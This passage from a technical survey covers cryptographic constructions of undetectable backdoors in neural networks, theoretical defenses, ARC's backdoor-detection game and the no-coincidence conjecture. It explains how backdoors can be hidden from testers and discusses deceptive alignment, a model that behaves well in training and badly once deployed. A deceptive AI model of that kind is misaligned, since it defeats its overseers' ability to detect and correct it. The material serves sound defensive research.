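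The branch depends on a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. The circuit stores a 2λ-bit number and takes the branch only if some of the input's least significant bits form a seed that the generator stretches into that number.

The proof compares the clean and backdoored networks with a hypothetical third one, whose stored number is truly random. The generator can produce at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible numbers, so almost certainly no seed generates the stored number. In that case the branch never runs, and the third network computes the same function as the clean one. Obfuscation then prevents efficient testers from telling the two apart, provided their circuits have the same length. If the attacker replaces the random number with one generated from a secret seed, the branch can run.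 To notice the replacement, a tester would have to tell a pseudorandom number from a random one, which no efficient tester can do. Therefore, no efficient tester can tell the clean network from the backdoored one.

To lock the branch, the attacker needs a problem that is hard for random instances, which pseudorandom generators provide. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the simpler choice of a hard logic puzzle fails. Solving every such puzzle may be infeasible, but a tester with the solution to one particular puzzle built in would recognize that puzzle immediately.

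Adding a signature check also makes this backdoor non-replicable, so the construction combines properties that Goldwasser and colleagues had achieved only separately. The result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A version for language models also assumes a method of hiding messages in ordinary-looking prompts, and that version does not provide non-replicability.

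The construction is currently far too inefficient to use. The comparison with a clean network also favors the attacker, because the clean network is itself obfuscated and a reader would learn little from its weights. The theorem does not imply that anyone could hide the same branch in a network taken directly from ordinary training.

### A backdoor that withstands unlimited computation

A tester with unlimited time could defeat all the constructions so far by searching for the key. Bogdanov and colleagues removed this limitation for a class of deep networks. The first layer must be a frozen Gaussian matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m, with m much smaller than n. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

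The attacker picks a secret vector z, with every entry +1 or −1, and draws A at random under the condition that Az is almost zero. For any input x, the network then gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x. The earlier backdoors instead made similar inputs look different. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find any pair of distinct inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The attacker's advantage in closeness grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

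No test, however slow, can distinguish the clean and altered networks with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This limit shrinks as the compression increases, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and simply adding up the squares of the weights in A comes close to reaching it. Forcing Az toward zero removes almost all of the variation in one direction from each row, which lowers the expected total from mn to about mn − m. Random variation in the total is about √(2mn). In the image network that Bogdanov and colleagues built as a demonstration, n is 784 and m is 256, so the total falls by about 256 against random variation of about 634. A tester using this sum would guess correctly about 58% of the time.

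In a separate experiment with n = 100 and m = 10, the secret vector gave an output of length 1.6 × 10^-10, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. This shrinkage was far stronger than the theorem allows, so a tester with unlimited time could distinguish the matrix from a clean one. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient tester could, but have not proved it.

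Other work from 2026 aims at more realistic networks. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* uses sparse PCA to hide computationally undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers and reports extensive experiments. They also describe a construction by Eggen and colleagues that places the backdoor in a classifier's internal representations and survived several defenses in tests.

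### What undetectability implies for an estimator

An efficient estimator can always serve as a tester. Suppose some quantity equals v for clean networks and v + δ for backdoored ones, and an estimator without advice estimates it from the weights. The tester answers "backdoored" whenever the estimate exceeds the midpoint, v + δ/2. If the backdoor is undetectable, the tester must give this answer with almost the same probability p for clean and backdoored networks.

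On a clean network, the estimate is above the midpoint with probability p, and is then off by more than δ/2. On a backdoored network, it is at or below the midpoint with probability about 1 − p, and is then off by at least δ/2. These probabilities add up to about 1, so if a coin flip decides which network the estimator receives, it is off by at least δ/2 about half the time. If it is never off by more than δ/2 on clean networks, it is off by at least δ/2 on nearly every backdoored one.

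This argument doesn't depend on how the estimator works, so tracking more cumulants or making cleverer default assumptions cannot help as long as the estimator remains efficient. How serious this limitation is depends on the size of δ.

For an ordinary average, δ has to be negligible. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and anyone can efficiently draw inputs from the distribution. A tester can then run the network on about 10/δ² random inputs and check whether the average output is above the midpoint. By a standard bound on sampling error, this test is wrong less than 1% of the time. With δ = 0.01, it takes 100,000 runs. Unless δ is negligible, the number of runs is feasible for infinitely many security parameters, so even someone who never looks at the weights can detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about their definition, under which triggered inputs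 must make up a vanishing share of the data.

These backdoors therefore can't spoil an estimate of a network's average output on ordinary inputs. They also don't give sampling an advantage over estimators with any feasible amount of computation, because sampling is itself an efficient method without advice and the same argument applies to it. They do affect three other kinds of estimate.

**Tiny probabilities.** Without the signature check, the backdoored version of the obfuscated network with a 128-bit seed takes the hidden branch on random inputs with probability at least 2^-128. The clean version has no hidden branch, so its probability is 0. An estimator that had access to the branch but had no information about the stored number would estimate 2^-256 for the backdoored version, which is too low by a factor of at least 2^128. The error was only a factor of two for the planted hash digest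 discussed earlier, because that digest was no longer than the input. The matching sampling principle allows even the larger error, but the estimate would be useless for comparing how dangerous two networks are.

Suppose an honest training procedure produces classifiers whose answers never change when someone alters the input slightly. The share of inputs with a nearby input that gets a different answer is then 0, but an undetectable backdoor can raise it to 1. In that case the gap δ between the two shares is 1, so an efficient estimator must be off by at least a half about half the time. Sampling does not expose the difference, because the tester would still have to find a nearby input that changes the answer for each sampled input. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a major obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust.

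The bank's classifier might approve 30% of ordinary applications but 100% of those that the company has altered to trigger the backdoor. Anyone with the key could measure the approval rate for altered applications in a few dozen runs, but nobody can produce those applications without the key, so the limit on δ does not apply.

In the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, by contrast, the clean and altered networks are statistically close, so any property of the weights, even one that is infeasible to compute, has nearly the same distribution in both. Clean networks therefore also contain pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. Nobody can efficiently find these pairs in a clean network, but the attacker knows where they are in an altered one. An estimator could correctly report that such pairs exist in both kinds of network.

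These theorems rule out efficient ways of finding the key from the finished network, but they don't show that a backdoor lacks a short explanation. The key is itself short advice, and it is often easy to verify. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using z as proof of who trained a network, since anyone can check it by comparing the network's outputs on two inputs. The δ/2 argument assumes that the estimator has only the network, so it doesn't apply to an estimator that also receives the key.

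### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. Each of the three additions is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. By repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer, the user can make an error very unlikely without finding out which inputs the program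 gets wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models that are accurate on average but may contain a backdoor. They only query the model and assume nothing about how the attacker built it. The defender can check its average accuracy with a modest number of labeled examples. Their main assumption is that the true labels follow a sufficiently simple pattern over a known distribution of inputs.

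One method produces an entire clean model. It works when the inputs are uniformly random bits and the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is a weighted sum of parities with no very small nonzero weights. Examples include functions that depend on only a few input bits and decision trees of limited depth. An accurate model must give noticeable weight to every parity in this sum, even if the model has a backdoor, so a known algorithm can find those parities by querying the suspect model. The defender then calculates their weights from fresh labeled data, so the attacker has no influence over them. For some of these functions, this is more efficient than training a new model.

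Here the defender uses the suspect model as a source of advice about which high-order relationships to examine, then measures them independently. Similarly, an estimator can calculate a cumulant once someone has pointed it out.

Another method corrects one answer at a time when the labels are close to a linear function. To estimate the label at a point x* that the attacker may have chosen, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*, so that each point on its own follows the normal input distribution. The suspect model is probably accurate at both points, so the defender can extend the line through its two answers to predict the label at x*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median prediction.

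With n input dimensions, learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n labeled examples. This method needs no labeled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n. However, extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor proportional to n. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces the factor to about n^0.9. A similar method works for polynomials of degree d, but the magnification grows roughly as n^d.

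Randomized smoothing, a common defense that adds random noise to the input and averages the answers, is less reliable than the linear method. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighborhood of a chosen input. The linear method uses random points spread across the entire distribution, where the attacker can't corrupt many answers without making the model visibly inaccurate.

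These results weaken the conclusion that an undetectable backdoor leaves the defender helpless in practice. But they cover tasks far simpler than a language model's, and their methods replace the suspect model's answers without explaining them, so the defender still has no estimate of what the original model would do on a triggered input. ARC has studied a different game, in which the defender sees an input that may contain the trigger and has to judge only that input.

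### What the theorems leave open

**Architectures.** The white-box theorems cover three kinds of network: networks with one hidden layer of random features, networks that their makers have obfuscated, and deep networks with a frozen random first layer. The last group excludes many ordinary classifiers, because a final layer that compresses its input into ten categories would violate the requirement to preserve distances. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated their backdoor on a network that turns images into lists of numbers instead of labels. None of the three constructions covers a standard transformer, the architecture behind current language models, unless its maker has obfuscated it.

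The backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues sit in random weights that training never changes. In most networks, training adjusts every layer, and nobody has proved that these backdoors would survive it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite a network so that further training by gradient descent has no effect on it, but the rewriting adds redundant copies of the network, which someone reading the weights could notice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can persist in a similar way.

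Trained weights also have structure from the data, and this could either help an attacker hide a backdoor or make tampering easier to detect. The theorems on random weights don't settle which, because their proofs depend on knowing the exact distribution of the honest weights.

In these theorems, the tester examines the network only after the attacker has finished. Even a complete record of the training data and supposedly random numbers would not expose the Fourier backdoor, since the attacker can present the tampered vectors as honest random draws. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly, so that the attacker cannot choose them. The client would also need proof that the company had followed the agreed procedure. This could work when a client buys only computing power, but it is much harder when the client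 also relies on the company's expertise to design the training. A process that gathered advice while the attacker's own code ran would have an advantage over these testers, because it could record the key when the code generated it.

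## Theorems on catching a backdoor at the moment it is triggered

A monitor on a deployed model sees each input as it arrives, so it might recognize an input that triggers a backdoor even if nobody inspecting the weights beforehand could tell that the model contains one. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) turned this problem into a game between an attacker and a defender. They proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can usually win if the backdoor is rare enough. They also proved that, under two cryptographic assumptions, an efficient defender can do no better than guess for general circuits.

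### The rules of the game

The game uses functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1. Every function must belong to an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, by a random draw from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on x*, but the probability that it disagrees with f on a random input from D can be at most ε.
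4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time. The defender also wins automatically if f* breaks the limits in step 3. The defender can read the function's full description, run it on any input, and draw more inputs from D.

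Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues required their defender's answers to be accurate only on average. Here the defender in effect has to work out the original function's output on one particular input.

### Why chance picks the trigger

The order of the first three steps matters. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, with every input equally likely. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could choose an f whose single 1 is at x* and an f* whose single 1 is at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then receive a function with its 1 at a random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no method could do better than random guessing.

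Under the actual rules, the attacker has to commit to f first. The trigger x* is random, so it is almost certainly not the one input where f outputs 1. Then f outputs 0 on x*, and f* has to output 1 there. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input they received. This strategy fails with probability 2^-n.

### The threshold for a defender with unlimited time

For a general class, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, the class of functions that output 1 for numbers inside some interval and 0 elsewhere has VC dimension 2. It can produce all four patterns on the numbers 3 and 7, because some intervals contain both, some contain neither, some contain only 3, and some contain only 7. It can't produce every pattern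 on three numbers, because any interval that contains the smallest and the largest also contains the middle one. The class of functions with a single 1 has VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs.

Christiano and colleagues show that for a class of VC dimension d, the best win probability a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε. Their proof supplies the multiples. Some method always wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker holds every method to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these figures are above one half. Backdoors therefore become hard to catch when ε is around 1/d. For a class with d = 1,000, the bounds are:

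| Largest allowed disagreement, ε | Win probability a defender can guarantee | Limit an attacker can impose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (guessing) | 50.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% (guessing) | 95.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |

In the first row, the attacker takes 1,000 inputs on which the class can produce every pattern and makes them equally likely. They choose f's answers at random on all but one of these inputs, and then change only the answer at x*. The altered list of answers is as random as the original, so the defender has almost no way to tell them apart. With a smaller ε, the attacker must give each of these inputs a smaller probability and put the remaining probability on the one input whose answer was not chosen at random. The trigger is then usually that input, so the attack fails.

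ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, so the threshold for a network with a billion parameters would be around one input in a billion. If the training set has about as many examples as the network has parameters, a backdoor that fires more often than this would come up during training, which would tend to remove it. ARC therefore considers it reasonable to assume that surviving backdoors fall below the threshold, where defense is possible in principle.

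### Relearning the function and taking a vote

In the winning method, the defender tries to predict the original function's output on the suspect input. They run the function they received on a batch of random inputs, train a predictor on the results, and apply it to the suspect input. They repeat this with fresh batches and reject the input if most predictions differ from the received function's output.

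If a batch contains no input on which f and f* disagree, its answers are the same as f's, so the predictor learns only about f. Because x* was drawn at random after the attacker fixed f, it is no different from any other random input to f, and the usual learning guarantees apply. A classical algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth mispredicts such an input with probability at most d/m after m − 1 examples.

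Larger batches produce more accurate predictors but are more likely to include an altered input. With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the proof uses batches of 200,000. Each predictor then has an error rate of at most 0.5%, and each batch has at most a 20% chance of including an altered input. Voting deals with the contaminated batches, because with 2,000 batches the probability that a quarter or more are contaminated is below 0.005%. The remaining risk is that many predictors make the same mistake, which the proof bounds at about 1% for a clean function and 2% for a backdoored one. These average to 1.5%, which gives the 98.5% in the table.

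The classical predictor takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also analyze a defense that needs no retraining. The defender picks a random function from the class, strongly favoring functions that rarely disagree with the one they received, and compares the two on the suspect input. This does almost as well, with an extra logarithmic factor in the error, and the defender only has to pick one function. ARC hopes that approximating this defense will take less compute than repeated learning.

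### When learning helps and when it is unnecessary

An efficient defender must run in polynomial time, and in return the attacker must keep ε below one over some polynomial. Every class that an efficient algorithm can learn in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense is also efficiently defendable, because that algorithm can replace the slow predictor in the voting method. A PAC learning algorithm takes random labeled examples and, with high probability, produces a hypothesis that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs.

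The converse is false, because some classes of functions can be defended but not learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues give an example made of 2^n hash-like functions, one for each n-bit key, whose outputs come from a shared table of random bits. No efficient algorithm can learn them, because a function's outputs on some inputs give no information about its outputs on others. But any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no function similar enough to f to use as f*, and the defender wins by always accepting.

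That makes defense trivial, so Christiano and colleagues extend the class by letting each function have one special-cased input, written openly in its description. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the suspect input is the special case. The class is still impossible to learn efficiently, so random-looking answers alone do not protect a backdoor. The example depends on a random table that every function can consult, though they conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace it.

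Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, branching on each result, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count how many different bits the tree checks on the suspect input and reject the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to win 99% of the time. A leaf at depth k, which the tree reaches after checking k different bits, receives a fraction 2^-k of all inputs. Leaves at depth 17 or more each receive less than one input in 100,000, so together they receive less than 1% of inputs, and the trigger x* almost always lands on a leaf of f at depth 16 or less. Every input that shares x*'s leaf in both f and f* gets different answers from the two trees, and these inputs make up at least 2^-(depth in f + depth in f*) of all inputs. If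 ε is below 10^-10, the two depths must add up to at least 34, so the depth in f* is at least 18 and the defender catches the trigger by rejecting inputs that land at depth 17 or more.

This defense takes about as long as evaluating the tree once, and the defender never runs the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. As far as they knew, nobody had determined whether random examples are enough to learn decision trees efficiently, even with uniform inputs.

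It is tempting to extend the idea to Boolean formulas, which combine bits with AND, OR and NOT, by flagging any input that gives some gate an improbable combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample. The four-bit version has the original formula x₃ AND x₄, and the backdoored one

f* = (((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

The two disagree only on the input 1110. In the general version with n bits, they also disagree on a single input, yet every gate of f* receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger doesn't give any gate an unusual combination.

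This backdoor involves no cryptography, and rewriting the formula can reveal it. Setting the last bit to 0 reduces f* to an AND of all the other bits, which is true for only one of their 2^(n−1) combinations. No one knows whether efficient defenders can always win on formulas. If taking cube roots modulo a large composite number is hard, as is usually assumed, formulas can't be learned efficiently, so a successful defense would have to use something other than learning.

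### A circuit that hides one altered answer

For polynomial-size circuits in general, efficient defense fails if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator iO turns a circuit C into a scrambled circuit iO(C) that behaves the same way. Formally, for any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and agree on every input, and for every efficient test T,

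|P(T outputs 1 on iO(C₀)) − P(T outputs 1 on iO(C₁))|

must be negligible. The definition doesn't directly promise to hide any difference in behavior, not even on a single input. The attacker therefore needs a second tool, a puncturable pseudorandom function.

Whoever holds the key K can compute the function's output bit C_K(x) for every input x, and can produce a punctured key for a chosen input x*. The punctured key is enough to compute C_K(x) for every other input, but C_K(x*) looks like a fair coin flip to someone who has only that key. One-way functions are enough to build functions with this property.

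The attacker makes all inputs equally likely, picks K at random and uses the obfuscated circuit for C_K as f. After seeing x*, they write a new circuit that stores the wrong answer, 1 − C_K(x*), for x* and uses the punctured key on every other input. They obfuscate this circuit to obtain f*, which differs from f on only one of the 2^n inputs.

The proof compares f and f* with an intermediate circuit that, like f*, uses the punctured key and a stored answer for x*, but stores the correct answer. This circuit behaves exactly like f, so once the attacker has padded the circuits to the same size, obfuscation prevents an efficient defender from telling the two apart, even with x* in hand. The intermediate circuit and f* differ only in the stored bit. To tell which has the wrong bit, a defender would have to predict C_K(x*) from the punctured key, which no efficient algorithm can do much better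 than chance. The defender therefore can't distinguish f from f* either, and wins with probability at most negligibly above one half.

Requiring the defender to be efficient greatly increases its chance of failure here. A class of circuits that each take at most a trillion bits to describe has a VC dimension of at most a trillion. For such a class, with n = 256, the unlimited defender's voting method would fail with probability below about 10^-63. An efficient defender facing the same attack could do barely better than chance.

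Both assumptions are unproved, but obfuscation was long the more doubtful of the two. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020) recounts how researchers broke a series of candidate obfuscators proposed from 2013 onward. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) then gave the first construction based only on well-studied assumptions, though it was far from practical. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), it remains open whether any obfuscator can withstand quantum computers. The exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain logic puzzles, was refuted in October 2026, but this has little bearing on the theorem. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new algorithms are only slightly faster than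 exponential, and an efficient defender needs polynomial time.

### Judging one input from the finished circuit

Suppose an efficient score measures how unusual an input is, given the mechanism of a particular circuit. If the score flags 99% of triggers in the obfuscated construction, it must also flag very nearly 99% of ordinary inputs to the clean circuit, because otherwise the defender could use it to win the game. The same limit applies to any efficient heuristic estimator without advice.

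As with the earlier backdoors, the estimator's average is accurate, but the estimator can't determine whether the output on x* came from the same mechanism as the other outputs. If it models the outputs as fair coin flips, the default for a pseudorandom function, then 0 and 1 are equally likely on x*, so neither value is unexpected. A defender who has the trigger still needs the key to tell which mechanism produced the output.

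With the key K, the problem becomes easy, because the defender can compute C_K(x*) and see that the circuit gives the opposite answer. For n = 256, this advice is only 256 bits long. The defender can also test a proposed key by comparing the outputs it produces with the circuit's on a hundred random inputs, since a wrong key would normally match on only about half of them.

### A defender who watched the function being built

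The theorem does not cover a defender who watched the attacker and saw K before the obfuscation hid it. This gap matters for ARC because ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training but would behave badly once it detected signs that training was over. The developer of such a model can observe the whole training process, including the data.

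The analogy can make defense look either harder or easier than it would be against a deceptive model. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated punctured function, although Christiano and colleagues think a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. But the defender's successes depend on a random trigger. A deceptive model would act on signs picked out by its own reasoning, so the guarantee behind the voting method would no longer hold. Retraining a copy might also produce another deceptive model, since the original came from the same kind of process. Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defenses, which might detect a change in the part of the model that recognizes training, but they have few examples.

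ARC suggests changing the game to reflect these differences. The rules could give the defender a full trace of the attacker's computation, limit how much computation the attacker can use, or require the original function to be learned from a dataset. They could also let the attacker choose any trigger meeting a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows how much such restrictions can matter. It studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels in its training data. The model can then acquire the secret rule for which inputs are triggers only by learning it from labeled examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same public training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install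 it. This argument doesn't apply to the obfuscated circuit, because its attacker writes the function directly.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form, each with a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attacker could install the backdoor and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When the key was fully random, which made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. The defender in these tests starts with many inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers, which in practice might come from red teaming or from investigating a past attack. By contrast, the defender in ARC's game has a single input and does not know whether it is a trigger.

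## The no-coincidence conjecture for random reversible circuits

Every backdoor described so far has a short explanation, because someone built it and their key or random choices show how it works. But a circuit might do something extremely improbable that nobody planned. If it could do so for no reason, the default estimate would be wrong and no advice could correct it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that this doesn't happen. In its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman takes the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians feel sure of some statements that nobody has proved. They believe, for example, that all ten digits appear equally often in π, because they see no reason for any digit to appear more often than another. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has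 a reason.

Suppose 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. A million random digits typically contain 10% 3s, give or take 0.03 percentage points, so the excess would be more than 30 times the usual variation. Hilton, who also works at ARC, distinguishes Gowers's principle from ordinary induction. Someone reasoning by induction would expect 3s to keep making up 11% of the digits. Gowers's principle implies only that there is a reason for the excess, and that reason might affect only the early digits.

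A reason can fall short of a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand informally why, but as of early 2025 they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

### What ARC conjectures

To make the principle precise, ARC restricted it to reversible circuits. Each gate in such a circuit maps different inputs to different outputs, so a circuit C on 3n bits permutes the 2^(3n) possible inputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

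ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that reads a circuit C and an advice string π (no longer the number) and meets two conditions:

1. Whenever P(C) is true, some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The first condition requires only that good advice exists, not that anyone can find it. ARC suspects that the advice never needs to be much longer than the circuit's description.

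ARC suggests making "random" concrete by using circuits with n² layers of n gates each. In every layer, each wire goes into one randomly chosen gate, and each gate takes three wires. Three bits have eight possible combinations, and each gate applies one of the 8! = 40,320 permutations of those combinations.

P would be extremely unlikely if the outputs of a random circuit were independent random strings. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each would have a 2^-n chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that all of them miss is

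(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 3 there are 64 such inputs, and the chance is about 2 × 10^-4. For n = 10 there are about a million, and the chance is about 10^-445.

According to Hilton, ARC chose P to be so improbable that no circuit would be expected to satisfy it by chance. With ARC's random circuits, this requires n to be somewhat larger than 10. At n = 10, the choices of gates alone allow more than 10^4,600 circuits, so a great many should satisfy P by chance. At n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, and each has a chance of about 10^-455,000 of satisfying P, so the expected number that do is practically zero.

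Some circuits do satisfy P. The simplest flips every bit, so an input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n ones. A random circuit is also far more likely to satisfy P through structure of this sort than by luck. Suppose that one of the last n input bits passes through every layer without mixing with any other bit, and comes out flipped among the last n output bits. Any input ending in n zeros then has a 1 among its last n output bits, so P holds. A random gate passes a given bit along without mixing, flipped or unflipped, with probability 3/35. For n = 10 and 100 layers, the chance that some bit passes through every layer this way is roughly 10^-106, which is more than 10^300 times the chance of satisfying P by luck.

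ARC examined small random circuits that satisfy P and reports that the structure that makes P hold was obvious. The conjecture is that large circuits that satisfy P also have such structure, though it may be obvious only to someone with the right advice.

### Simpler versions that didn't work

Before turning to circuits, ARC tried the principle on random graphs. Each graph has three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with a probability of about 1/√n. With n = 10,000 and a probability of 1%, a graph has about a million triangles on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. A graph with 100 million triangles would be almost 50,000 standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, we would not expect even one of the 2^300,000,000 possible graphs to have that many.

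Hilton reports that the no-coincidence principle holds here. If a large graph has more than about n^1.75 triangles, there is advice that lets a verifier recognize it as unusual, while a random graph almost never has such advice. The verifier has to run in linear time, because with polynomial time it could just count the triangles. Hilton suggests proving this by writing the number of triangles as the trace of a product of matrices, one for each pair of groups. A large surplus of triangles then forces some matrix to stretch vectors unusually far in some direction, which the advice can specify. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents, which are hard to calculate exactly. ARC decided these settings were too simple to be a real test.

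The first version of the conjecture for circuits used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. One flaw was that many deep random circuits give the same output on every input, so always outputting 1 is not a coincidence. This happens because two inputs that produce the same values throughout some layer can't be separated by later layers, and more inputs merge this way as the circuit gets deeper. The other flaw was that the verifier did not need advice, since it could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1.

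ARC then gave the circuit 2n input bits and n output bits, and redefined the coincidence as the circuit never outputting all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because a circuit might output all zeros on only a few inputs. But different inputs still merge as they pass through a deep random circuit.

Reversible circuits never map two inputs to the same output, and sampling doesn't help with them either. With n = 100, someone testing random inputs that end in 100 zeros would need about 10^30 tries to find one that violates P in a typical circuit.

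The choice of gates still matters. A Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1, is reversible, but a circuit made only of Toffoli gates maps the all-zero input to itself. P would then always be false, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. Drawing from all 40,320 gates avoids this.

### How random are random reversible circuits?

The estimate e^(−2^n) treats a random circuit as a uniformly random shuffle of its inputs. Mathematicians have proved that a random circuit resembles such a shuffle if the observer sees only a few outputs. A random circuit is approximately k-wise independent if, for any k different inputs, the k outputs have almost the same distribution as k different random strings.

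Gowers proved in 1996 that random reversible circuits become approximately k-wise independent after polynomially many gates. Later work lowered the number of gates and handled simpler layouts. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) shows that a depth of about m·k², ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough for circuits on m wires whose gates act only on neighboring wires and alternate like bricks in a wall. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) reduces the depth to about √m·k³ by laying the wires out on a square grid. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (Gretta, He and Pelecanos, 2024) shows that about mk·log(1/ε) gates achieve an error of ε if gates can act on any three wires.

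Pairwise independence (k = 2) is enough to prove that P is rare. An input is a hit if it and its output both end in n zeros. The expected number of hits is 2^(2n) × 2^-n = 2^n, and if the outputs are pairwise independent, the variance is at most about 2^n. P holds only if there are no hits, which is 2^n below the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most 2^n/(2^n)² = 2^-n. For n = 100, P holds for at most about one random circuit in 10^30. Hilton said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P turned out not to be rare.

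This bound is much weaker than e^(−2^n), and approximate k-wise independence allows patterns that involve more than k outputs. Circuits made of two-bit gates have such a pattern. As Gay and colleagues note, each output bit of such a circuit is a parity of input bits, possibly flipped. If the circuit is deep and random, its outputs on any three inputs look independent. But the XOR of three outputs always equals the output on the XOR of the three inputs, so four queries reveal the pattern. Similarly, the four factors in the earlier parity example looked independent in any group of three but were not independent together.

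Four-wise independence defeated every efficient attack on block ciphers that Gay and colleagues knew of. Two decades earlier, Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff had conjectured that a shuffle composed of many simple random steps is pseudorandom if it is very nearly four-wise independent. A shuffle is pseudorandom if no efficient test can distinguish it from a uniformly random one. If the conjecture is true, as He and O'Donnell pointed out, their brickwork circuits are pseudorandom at a depth of about m.

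In *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*, Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025) refuted a common version of this conjecture. For any fixed k, they constructed simple steps whose composition is nearly k-wise independent but not pseudorandom. Each step can act on all the wires at once, but each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. They designed the steps to produce this failure, so the result does not show that circuits of uniformly random gates also fail to be pseudorandom.

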